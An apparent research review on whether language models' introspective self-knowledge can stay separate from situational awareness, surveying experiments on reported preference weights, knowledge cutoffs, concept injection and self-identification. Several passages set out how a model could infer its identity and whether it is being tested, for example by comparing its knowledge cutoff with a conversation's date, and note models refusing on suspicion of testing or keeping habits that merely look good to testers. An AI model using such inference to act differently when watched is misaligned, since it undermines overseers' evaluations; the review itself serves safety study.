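"Why did you say that?" can be a question about the considerations behind an answer or about why the speaker gives them so much weight. Suppose a model recommends one flat over another because it is quieter. Noise is one of its considerations, but the model may give noise so much weight because of its training, for instance because people in its training examples kept choosing quiet flats. A person can likewise know that they chose a flat because it was quiet without knowing that growing up beside a railway made them hate noise.

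A model can report that noise was a consideration without mentioning training. It would have to mention training only to explain fully why noise carries so much weight, because the weight came from training. A model without situational facts could accurately report the consideration and honestly say that it didn't know why it carried so much weight.

Some of a model's reasons are about its own circumstances. If a model refuses a request because it suspects that it is being tested, an accurate explanation has to mention that suspicion. A model that doesn't know tests exist couldn't give this explanation, but it also couldn't have refused for this reason, so its account of its reasons can still be complete.

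When existing models write out their reasoning, they often omit considerations that have nothing to do with their situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints to choose their answers, but their written reasoning mentioned the hints only a minority of the time. The hints were in the prompt, so the models could have reported them without knowing anything about training.

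### Reporting the weight of each consideration

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give each consideration in a decision. They created 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

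After training, the researchers used each model's new choices to work out which weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices, because the conversations contained none. Common sense wouldn't have helped much either, since the weights were random. The original models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

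The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for characters that hadn't appeared in the training at all, where the models used the preferences they already had. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. People asked to do something similar have reached about 0.80 at best.

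Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to make certain choices might also have given it a separate tendency to describe those choices correctly. The model's reports would then be accurate but not grounded, because changing how it made choices would not change its reports.

### Accurate reports that nobody trained

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, took up this problem in October 2026. They used the same kind of task with open models from the Qwen3 family, which let them examine and alter the networks. One character was Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. The value of an option x to a character was

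U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where x₁ to x₅ are features such as noise and price, each put on a scale from 0 to 1, and p₁ to p₅ are the character's hidden weights.

The researchers compared these hidden weights with the weights that the model's choices implied, and called the correlation between them decision performance. They called the correlation between the weights implied by its choices and the weights it reported faithfulness. Training rewarded only correct choices. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accurate reports came much later than good choices:

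| Point in training | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

For a while, the model chose well but couldn't report what its choices depended on. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the trained changes in successive layers. In the later version, information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suggest the model can report a preference only if that information is stored early enough for the parts of the network that produce words to use it.

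A second experiment supports this explanation. A model with 14 billion parameters didn't learn to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when they trained only later ones.

They also checked whether choices and reports had a common cause. They added a new character to each version of the large model and measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. They did this for 32 pairs of models. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced much more of the other in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. Unlike correct answers alone, this is direct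 evidence of grounding.

The delay may not be general. Some versions of Google's Gemma-4 with 31 billion parameters also learned to report accurately, but their reports improved at the same time as their choices. When the large Qwen3 model could reason before answering, its reports didn't show the same early collapse, though the researchers tested this in a single run. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters chose well but ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to be the reverse of their choices, and nobody knows why. The test for grounding distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because the two groups' scores overlap.

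This training included no information about the model's developers, architecture or deployment. A model can therefore learn to describe accurately what influenced its choices through practice at choosing. But Qwen3 had already been trained on text about AI and had gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that a model without that background would learn to do the same.

### Whether a report about a character is self-knowledge

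The prompts in these experiments ask a model to imagine that it is Prometheus choosing a hotel and then ask how heavily it weighted each feature. The model doesn't need a concept of itself as a language model to answer. It may not need a concept of itself at all, because it could treat the question as one about Prometheus.

This gives a sceptic a reason to deny that the reports are self-knowledge. Many people know that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin, but this isn't knowledge about themselves. The model might have inferred from the training examples that Prometheus hates noise, then used this belief both to choose his hotel and to describe his tastes. Its choices and reports would then both be caused by a belief about a fictional character.

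Stories about Holmes determine whether he plays the violin, regardless of what any reader would do. But here the researchers compared the reported weights with the weights the model itself used when it chose. If it had learned the wrong weights for Prometheus, a faithful report would have given those. The report is therefore accurate about how the network makes a certain kind of decision, even if the model takes it to be about Prometheus.

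Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Atkinson and colleagues count a report as introspection if it is accurate and grounded. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey's stricter definition, which also requires a representation of the internal state. The experiments with characters don't show that the models had such a representation.

These reports seem to count as self-knowledge in a thin sense. They resemble the reports of OracleBot, Kokotajlo's imagined system that knows its own states only as facts about something called OracleBot. They are good evidence that grounded knowledge of one's considerations needs neither situational facts nor a self-concept, but weaker evidence that a model could say "this is what moved *me*" under the same conditions. A more direct test would be to give a model random preferences without attaching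 them to a character, then ask what it weighs.

### Lasting dispositions

Researchers have run a test of this kind for broad tendencies. Plunkett and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking, although their training examples showed only risky choices and their prompts gave no hint of the tendency. The models may have had access to the tendency, or training may have changed their behavior and their self-descriptions separately. Song and colleagues suggest a version of the second explanation for a model trained to write insecure code, in which its pretraining text may have already linked such code with descriptions of people who write it.

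"I tend to take risks" describes more than the present conversation, so a model making this claim has to understand that it also acts on other occasions. It doesn't have to know who arranges those occasions or how many conversations it is having at once. The claim also implies a comparison. If the model compares itself with people, it only needs to know about people, but to claim "I take more risks than most models" it has to know what kind of system it is and how others of that kind behave.

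Whether a model needs situational facts to know its dispositions also depends on how it learns about them. People learn a lot about themselves by remembering what they have done, which a model with no memory between conversations can't do. It could instead imagine a situation and notice its own inclinations, as some patients with amnesia may do, and this requires no situational facts. Or it could have read that models with its name tend to flatter their users. It would then be relying on a situational fact, and its report might be out of date if its developers had since retrained it.

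### Internal mechanics

Knowledge of one's internal mechanics is the clearest exception to separability. A model can't accurately report that its answer formed in layer 38 without knowing what a layer is and that it has layers, and facts about its architecture are situational facts by definition. But some reports about internal states don't require this knowledge. A model could say that it is unsure without knowing that it has layers, just as people can say that they are in pain without knowing that they have nerves.

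Some experiments come close to the boundary between introspective self-knowledge and situational awareness. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, researchers altered a model's internal activity at one position and asked it which position they had altered, if any. The text the model could see was unchanged, so a correct answer had to depend on the internal change. The model needed a way to refer to the position, but it didn't need to know what an activation is. A model with no knowledge of neural networks could report that something was unusual at that position, but it couldn't explain what had happened there.

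Current models have little knowledge of their own mechanics, even with plenty of text about neural networks to draw on. *Me, Myself, and π* distinguishes introspection on a model's policy from introspection on the parameters and activations that produce its responses, and describes the second kind as very limited even in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, contrasts language models with older rule-based programs, which could display the rule they had just applied. It concludes that language models can have privileged access to their own states for some tasks in favourable conditions, but not reliably.

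Overseers might not lose much if a model lacked this kind of self-knowledge, because they can examine its layers and activations directly and supply the technical vocabulary themselves when they interpret its reports. The facts the model would need are also fairly general. It could understand that it is a neural network with layers without knowing which company trained it or whether anyone was testing it.

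## How a model could infer its circumstances from what it knows of itself

A model that notices a gap in its knowledge may look for the cause, and the cause lies in its training. The same is true of most other things it could learn about itself. Its habits, strengths and blind spots came from its training text and from the way its developers adjusted it, so an accurate description of them is evidence about how it was made. This suggests an argument that introspective self-knowledge would not stay separate from situational awareness for long:

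1. A model that introspects well knows some lasting facts about itself, such as roughly when its knowledge of events ends.
2. Some accounts of its origins make those facts more likely than others do.
3. A capable reasoner that knows which AI systems exist, and how developers train them, can work out which account fits best.
4. Since the facts are about the reasoner, it will take the best account to be about itself and act on it.
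5. So a capable model that introspects well will become situationally aware.

To infer its circumstances from what it knows of itself, a model needs an introspective clue, background knowledge about AI, and self-location (recognizing that this knowledge applies to it). This possibility mainly threatens the claim that introspective self-knowledge stays separate from situational awareness when a model is in use. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) warned that models could infer how people evaluate and deploy them from the scope of their own knowledge.

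### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model knows that it is one of four language models, A, B, C and D, and thinks each equally likely. It then notices that its knowledge thins out after mid-2025. If it were A, whose training text ended at about that time, the chance of its noticing this would be 0.8. If it were any of the others, the chance would be 0.1, because it would have to be misjudging its own knowledge. By Bayes' rule,

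P(A | clue) = (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.275 ≈ 0.73.

The probability of each other candidate falls from 0.25 to about 0.09. Information theory measures the model's uncertainty in bits, as

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the four candidates. Four equally likely candidates give 2 bits, the amount that two yes-or-no questions could settle. After the clue, about 1.28 bits remain, so the model has gained about 0.72 bits.

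It would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time, but a second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability of A to 0.96. With a hundred candidates, three such clues would raise it from 0.01 to 0.84, and a fourth would raise it to 0.98. Real clues would seldom be independent, because models from the same developer share data and methods, so a real model would need more of them. It would also need fairly good introspection. If the two chances were 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, the first clue would raise the probability of A only to 0.40, a gain of about 0.08 bits.

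Once the model believes that it is A, it can apply everything it has read about A to itself, including who developed it and how they test it. Its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, doesn't by itself reveal whether the current conversation is a test, because the cutoff is the same in tests and in ordinary use. But the model could compare the cutoff with the date of the conversation. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and gives its cutoff as January 2025. A model that knew of such gaps between cutoff and release, found that its own knowledge ended in January and saw a message dated February could conclude that it was probably still being used inside the company.

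### The same clue without the idea of a trained model

Now suppose the model has never come across the idea of a system trained on text. It might know the names A, B, C and D but have no idea what kind of thing they refer to. It would then have no reason to expect the clue more from one than from another. If it gives the clue a probability of 0.1 under each,

P(A | clue) = (0.25 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.25,

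which is where it started. It has gained nothing, and the result would be the same for any other shared probability.

More likely, the model would not consider A, B, C or D. Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses the reasoner already has, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. The model would compare other explanations, such as that it has been ill or has lived somewhere without news since the middle of 2025. The clue could strongly favour one of these, which would make the model more confident in a false belief about its situation.

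This protection could fail if the model comes up with a new hypothesis about what it is. A model might notice that it can write in forty languages but doesn't remember learning any of them, which would be very unlikely if it were human. A careful reasoner that finds all its hypotheses implausible has a reason to look for new ones, and it might use what it knows about statistics, computing and mimicry to arrive at the idea of a machine that learned from text. Bayes' rule doesn't help estimate how likely this is, because it doesn't cover where hypotheses come from. The small OLMo 2 model that described a human life when asked for its own diary showed no sign of noticing anything wrong, but a much more capable model might.

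### Habits that models can report

The argument starts from the premise that models can know lasting facts about themselves, and the best-known evidence for this is Betley and colleagues' risk-taking models. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used open models from the Gemma and Qwen families to repeat that experiment and two others by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned one model to prefer risky lotteries, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it itself.

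The researchers then asked the models about these habits, for example whether the code they write is secure. They classed 100% of the answers about the lotteries as self-aware, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about the two secret words. The training behind these results made only the smallest possible adjustment of its kind to a single layer of the network. Adding one fixed pattern to the network's internal activity produced much the same answers.

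The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When the researchers used the pattern for one habit and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers were self-aware. These models therefore seem to know about particular habits without having a general ability to examine themselves. A model like this could have only some of the clues that would identify it.

Some of the questions also revealed part of the answer. One began with the statement that the researchers had fine-tuned the model to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, then asked which way it thought that was, so the model only had to name the behavior. Other questions asked only whether it preferred risk or safety, which a model can answer without any idea of training. The experiments show that models can describe habits they acquired in training, but a model would still have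 to infer from such a habit that somebody had trained it.

### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

Researchers can check the clue in the worked example fairly directly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026, such as a month's inflation rate or a company's share price. In one version of each question, the model chose among a few values. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers could compare the date when a model's accuracy dropped with the date when it stopped choosing answers that included a claim to know.

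For OpenAI's GPT-5, both dates fell in the third quarter of 2024, which matches the cutoff OpenAI gives. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, but the model still claimed knowledge of the next seven quarters. GPT-4o's claims extended one quarter past its knowledge, or six quarters under a different threshold for where knowledge ends.

GPT-5 was worse at judging single facts. It chose the right value 76% of the time on questions where simple strategies would not work, but claimed to know only 38% of the facts it was asked about. It also chose the right value for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, when guessing would have given about 27%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct. A model can evidently be right about the outline of its knowledge while being wrong about much of the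 detail, and it needs only the outline to infer its circumstances.

Even GPT-5's success has two possible explanations. It may have noticed where its knowledge ends, or it may have learned its official cutoff in post-training and stopped claiming to know about events after that date. Qian and colleagues favour the second explanation for the models they tested. If they are right, the model derived its apparent self-knowledge from a fact about its situation, which reverses the argument's inference. GPT-5's claims also changed easily when the researchers told it to answer as if it were a date before the event. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed.

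Asking a model directly for its training cutoff produces worse answers. Pęzik and colleagues compared models' stated cutoffs with their performance on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, although it answered questions well about events up to late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, although its accuracy dropped only for events two years later. September 2021 was also the cutoff of the models behind early versions of ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B may have been repeating training text about them. Either model could have given a better answer by checking which events it remembered.

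Accurate introspection could yield more than one date. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell for events from February 2023 and again, much more sharply, for events from December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect different phases of training. A model that noticed both drops would have a more distinctive clue to its identity, but only if it knew which models had been trained in this way.

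### A date hidden in grammar

The verb tenses a model predicts also reflect when its training text ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which verbs models predicted after "In 1960 there" and after the same words with other years. The models predicted "was" or "were" for early years and "is", "are" or "will" for later ones. Across 13 base models, the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely than past ones was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training text.

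This clue comes from the way people write about the past and the future, so it would remain even if someone tried to keep a model ignorant by removing every sentence about language models from its training data.

However, the models did not use the clue when asked what year it was. After pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave years that varied with the prompt and averaged 2016, although its training text ran to 2023. It settled on 2023 only after supervised fine-tuning. The year a model states and the year its verbs imply also have different internal causes. Instructions saying it was some other year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time, but the implied year only 1.7% of the time.

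A model can contain good evidence about its own training and fail to use it, though this may change as models improve. If a good reasoner knew that it had learned from text, it could consider which verb tense sounds natural after "In 2024 there" and infer when that text was written.

### Recovering a fact that nobody stated

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can combine scattered clues with background knowledge. They were concerned that developers might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough indirect evidence for the model to work it out.

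In their main example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and hidden ones, which had labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. No single statement identified the hidden city. After training, without the distances in its prompt or any written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time, and it could also say what people eat there.

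In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could identify which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it gave to the two answers for 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

These results best support the inference argument for a model that already knows all about language models and lacks only the knowledge that it is one. GPT-3.5 was in the corresponding position, since it already knew about Paris and the researchers had withheld only the fact that City 50337 was Paris. The experiment gives much less reason to think that a model could arrive at the idea of a language model if it had never encountered that idea.

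One of the harder tasks came a little closer to this. Models saw pairs of input and output numbers, where one of two rules, such as subtracting one or multiplying by three, had produced the output. The data didn't name the rules or indicate that there were two. When later asked to pick out the rules, the models did poorly, though better than the chance baseline. The rules were still familiar arithmetic, though.

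Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, because the results varied a lot and depended on how the questions were worded. That is weak reassurance now, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, current models are far more capable than either, and a deployed model can usually reason at length before it answers.

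### From behaviour to a name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closest to testing the whole inference from a model's behaviour to its identity. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross always gives the wrong answer and says only "yes" or "no", and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' replies.

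They then gave the model a conversation in which the assistant had been answering in German, and asked for its name and how it behaves. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without the earlier conversation, so the German replies raised the odds of that name more than fivefold. Versions of GPT-4o that had never been given the descriptions didn't identify themselves as any of the three when given the same replies. This is what the worked example predicts for a model that has the clue but lacks the hypothesis.

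The effect was fragile, since GPT-4o did not recognise itself as Albatross or Axolotl in this way, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The clue also came from German replies that anyone reading the conversation could see, not from introspection. Another model had written those replies, but GPT-4o treated them as its own because they appeared under the assistant's label.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to have the habit instead of showing it examples in the conversation. They trained it in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. For the first five rounds, the model called itself Axolotl more often than it had before fine-tuning. But this peaked after the second round and fell below its starting level by the sixth, while the habit stayed strong. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the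 descriptions. If so, it lost the background knowledge it needed to infer its name from its behaviour.

### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

An older proposal would block the inference by removing self-knowledge. Steven Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, described a system that learns to predict data from the internet and builds a model of the world with no concept of "me" in it. People would ask it for scenarios rather than advice. To find a cure for cancer, they would have it output the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and then try the treatment in that scenario.

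Byrnes imagined an AI system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that supercomputer without concluding that it was that project. He argued that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective, just as Hume held that no "ought" follows from an "is". Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world but not which god they are, illustrate the same point.

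This barrier stops only a system that starts with no first-person knowledge. A model that can report "my knowledge thins out after mid-2025" already has some, and can match it with what it has read about various systems. Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, could find out who he was in the same way. Introspection therefore gives a model the first-person knowledge that Byrnes's oracle lacks. Of Kokotajlo's imagined systems, OracleBot would be fairly unlikely to make the inference, because it knows its states only in the third person, but GamerFriend could make it as soon as it learned about language models.

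In the discussion that followed Byrnes's post, one commenter suggested that a system would be safe if it received no information that it had influenced. Byrnes replied that before a system can plan to affect the world, it needs knowledge of itself, such as "I am thinking about turtles", and knowledge of what its outputs cause, for instance that programmers read them and change their behaviour. He proposed to cut off the self-knowledge by keeping information about the computation out of the system's model of the world, which he considered a problem of hardware and software design. Conversely, a model with introspection but no situational awareness would know that it was thinking about turtles but know nothing about the programmers. Byrnes agreed with the commenter that achieving this by controlling what the system learns about the world would be very hard.

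The commenter had seen a similar attempt fail while working for a company that sold insights to advertisers. The company removed personal information from its customer data before exporting it. The exported data met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity to about three people on average. It could do this by combining details that reveal little separately, and there are far fewer language models than people. However, tracing a customer requires other information about real people to match with the scrubbed data, and a model with no knowledge of AI systems would have nothing to match itself with.

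Another commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but objected that nobody knows how to build one. A system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it is part of that world, so training could produce this knowledge without anybody intending it. Byrnes conceded the point for one of his own examples, an idealised computer that searches all possible programs for the one that best predicts the internet. Even though the search has no concept of itself, the program it finds might have one. A developer who wants to withhold situational facts faces the same difficulty, because choosing the data and the training method doesn't guarantee what the network will work out.

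Another objection was that a system's ignorance of itself may not be enough to make it safe. Evolution has no knowledge of itself, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes answered that evolution is easier to control than a system that plans, because it has no foresight and can only build on changes that happen to succeed. But developers also select among models, keeping those that do well on tests, so a model that knows nothing about tests could still have habits that survived because they looked good to testers.

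Byrnes soon became less keen on the idea, and later on the broader plan of building safe oracles by training systems only to predict. By August 2019 he thought that a predictive system could be safe without being unaware of itself. He also thought that cutting off its information about its own workings might make it worse at understanding the world, because it helps to know how one came to believe something. That concern applies at least as much to a model that lacks situational facts. If it doesn't know that it learned from text, it can't suspect that a belief came from a joke on a forum, or that a claim seems familiar only because thousands of web pages copied it.

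## Whether a model introspects better when told what it is

Self-knowledge may help a model work out its circumstances, but a model might also need to know what it is before it can make sense of its own states, much as a patient who has learned some anatomy can describe a pain better. One experiment seems to support this. Researchers gave a model a short document about how transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, could introspect. The probability that the model reported a hidden change inside itself rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, but other results from the same experiment make it doubtful that the facts in the document caused the increase.

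### How concept injection works

The experiment uses a method called concept injection, which Lindsey developed to check a model's reports against a state that the researcher has put there. It relies on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer for each token it reads. To find the pattern for "bread", the researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the activations at one layer just before the answer begins, and subtracts the average for many other words. What remains is a vector, v, that roughly represents bread. The researcher then adds it to the network's activations, h, while the model is dealing with some other text:

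h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The text the model can see doesn't change. Finally, the researcher explains that someone may have injected a "thought" into the model and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept and gave a coherent answer. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models Lindsey tested never claimed to detect a thought. Injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no didn't make the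 models say yes more often.

Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one response denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections produced garbled text.

Explaining the experiment to the model seems to matter. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 responses suggested introspection. However, the model learns from the explanation not only about itself but also what to look for and what kind of answer is wanted. A person asked whether they notice anything unusual may not mention a faint hum that they would confirm if asked about it.

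### A document about transformers

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues varied the explanation systematically in *Latent Introspection* (2026). Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A transformer stores some intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept vector into the middle third of the layers while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, then measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". The text of the conversation was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect one only from the stored results.

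They used 24 prompts, made from four descriptions of the intervention and six choices of background document:

- The first description truthfully told the model that the researcher could inject concepts into its activations. The second falsely claimed that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. The third was vague, and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" without explaining how the researcher had made it so. The fourth was poetic and asked whether anything was "echoing".
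- The background was either nothing or one of five texts of similar length. The text that matters most here explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones in a transformer, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The others were Latin filler, a poetic text about salience, a cheerful text about gardening, and a short history of introspection in human psychology.

With the true description and no document, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document on transformers, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The researchers also calculated balanced accuracy,

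½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)],

which is 50% for a model that is only guessing. Under the true description, it was 50.1% without a document, about 70% with the document on transformers and at most 57% with any other. The gardening text copied the document's opening, telling the reader that they may have heard that they can't grow vegetables on a balcony, "but this is incorrect". An encouraging tone was therefore not enough, and neither was the subject of introspection.

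This is the best evidence that facts about itself help a model to introspect. But the document combined an explanation of how transformers work, an assurance that the model could introspect, and a report that other models had done so. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test these parts separately. The assurance alone might have made the model more likely to say yes, even if the technical explanation didn't help it detect anything.

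### Prompts that worked without the true explanation

With the vague description, the model reached 68% balanced accuracy without a document and between 72% and 84% with one. Accuracy was highest with the Latin filler. The model therefore did at least as well without being told what had been done to it.

The false description worked about as well as the true one, and with the document on transformers it scored higher, at 84% compared with 70%. If the model had used the description to work out where to look, the false one should have misled it.

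These results show that the model didn't need an accurate account of the intervention, but not that it could have done without any facts about itself, because the true, false and vague prompts all begin with the statement that it is a transformer-based language model. The false description also resembles the true one, since in both, a researcher has changed the network to favour some concept. The vague question may also be easier, since a concept can seem salient to a model that doesn't know anyone has interfered with it.

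Only the poetic description left such facts out. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and measured how much information the network's later layers carried about which one it was. Perfect identification would have given log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The highest figure, 1.66 bits, came from the poetic description combined with the history of human introspection, neither of which mentions AI. With the same description, the document on transformers gave the lowest figure, 1.21 bits. The later layers could evidently carry this information without a prompt about AI, although the model's yes-or-no answers in the highest-scoring condition were no better than chance.

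The document's effect also varied from one model to another. These are the balanced accuracies under the true description:

| Model | No document | Document on transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document raised Llama's false positive rate to 97%. Together with an accuracy of 37.9%, this implies that the model reported only about 73% of real injections, so it reported injected thoughts more often when there were none. Almost any document helped Qwen2.5-72B, whose best result, 96.6%, came from the false description and the poetic text about salience.

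All three models had already learned about language models in training. A prompt can add to that knowledge but can't remove it, so none of the 24 conditions shows how a model without it would have performed.

### What post-training changes

Comparing models before and after post-training comes closer to removing a model's knowledge of what it is. Lindsey found that base models often claimed to detect injected thoughts, but were no more accurate than chance. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same in Google's Gemma3-27B. The base version reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. The post-trained version could tell the two kinds of trial apart and gave no false positives.

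Detection appears at about the same time as post-training teaches a model that it is an AI system, but this does not show that a model must learn what it is before it can introspect. Post-training also teaches a model to answer questions directly, avoid unfounded claims and refuse some requests, and any of these could explain the improvement.

Macar and colleagues tried to separate the causes using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. They subtracted the rate of false positives from the rate of detection, so that a model with no ability to tell the trials apart would score zero. The third to sixth rows are models that they trained themselves on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers:

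| Version of the model | Detection minus false positives, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official model after preference training | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned model with their own preference training | +14.4 |
| Base model with the same preference training, skipping fine-tuning | +8.4 |
| Fine-tuned model with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
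| Fine-tuned model with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The ability to detect injections therefore came from preference training, not supervised fine-tuning. Yet in the small OLMo 2 model that Šekrst studied, supervised fine-tuning had already made the model refer to itself as an AI much more often. If the larger model learned its identity at the same stage, knowing what it was did not enable it to detect injections.

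The subject of the preference data mattered little. Macar and colleagues trained separate models on pairs from one domain at a time, and every domain had some effect. Mathematics alone gave a score of +7.8, code +8.3 and multilingual text +14.9. Training without the safety data, which would be expected to contain many statements about being an AI, still gave +11.5. Comparing two solutions to an equation seems unlikely to teach a model about its developers. The model more likely learns to choose the better of two responses, which could help it distinguish real detections from invented ones.

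This weakens the case that introspection depends on situational awareness but doesn't refute it, because the models trained on single domains had all gone through supervised fine-tuning first. The model that skipped fine-tuning was trained on a mixture that probably included some answers about being an AI. Every model was also told in its prompt that it was a transformer-based language model.

Base models also do better at other tests. Earlier work showed that they can estimate what they know, and two studies suggest that they can also locate a disturbance in their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one, and asked which it was. They disturbed the activations either by setting some to zero at random (dropout) or by adding random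 noise. The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B performed above chance, and every later version exceeded 95%.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences, so guessing which one would be right 11.1% of the time. The base version of OLMo 3 32B named the correct sentence in 89.6% of trials. The prompt said that something might alter "the model's internal processing" of the sentences, but didn't tell OLMo that it was that model. A correct answer therefore required no more self-location than OracleBot has.

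The base model is an imperfect example of a model with no information about what it is, because its training data included text about AI and, later in pretraining, some assistant dialogues. The task may also be easy. The 89.6% came from a disturbance four times the size of a typical activation, made at the network's first layer. A disturbance of the same strength at layer 6 gave 37.7%. A simple classifier could identify the location from the activations at above-chance accuracy even in an untrained network with random weights. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may find the altered sentence from a superficial trace, without broader access to its own computation.

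### Having access to a state and being willing to report it

A model that answers "no" when asked whether it is in a certain state may lack access to that state, meaning that the state never reaches the processes that could use it in a report. Or it may have access but also a strong tendency to deny being in such states.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of the second possibility when they took the network's final step, which turns activations into next-word probabilities, and applied it to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64 and in some conditions neared 100% around layer 60. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so the model usually answered "no".

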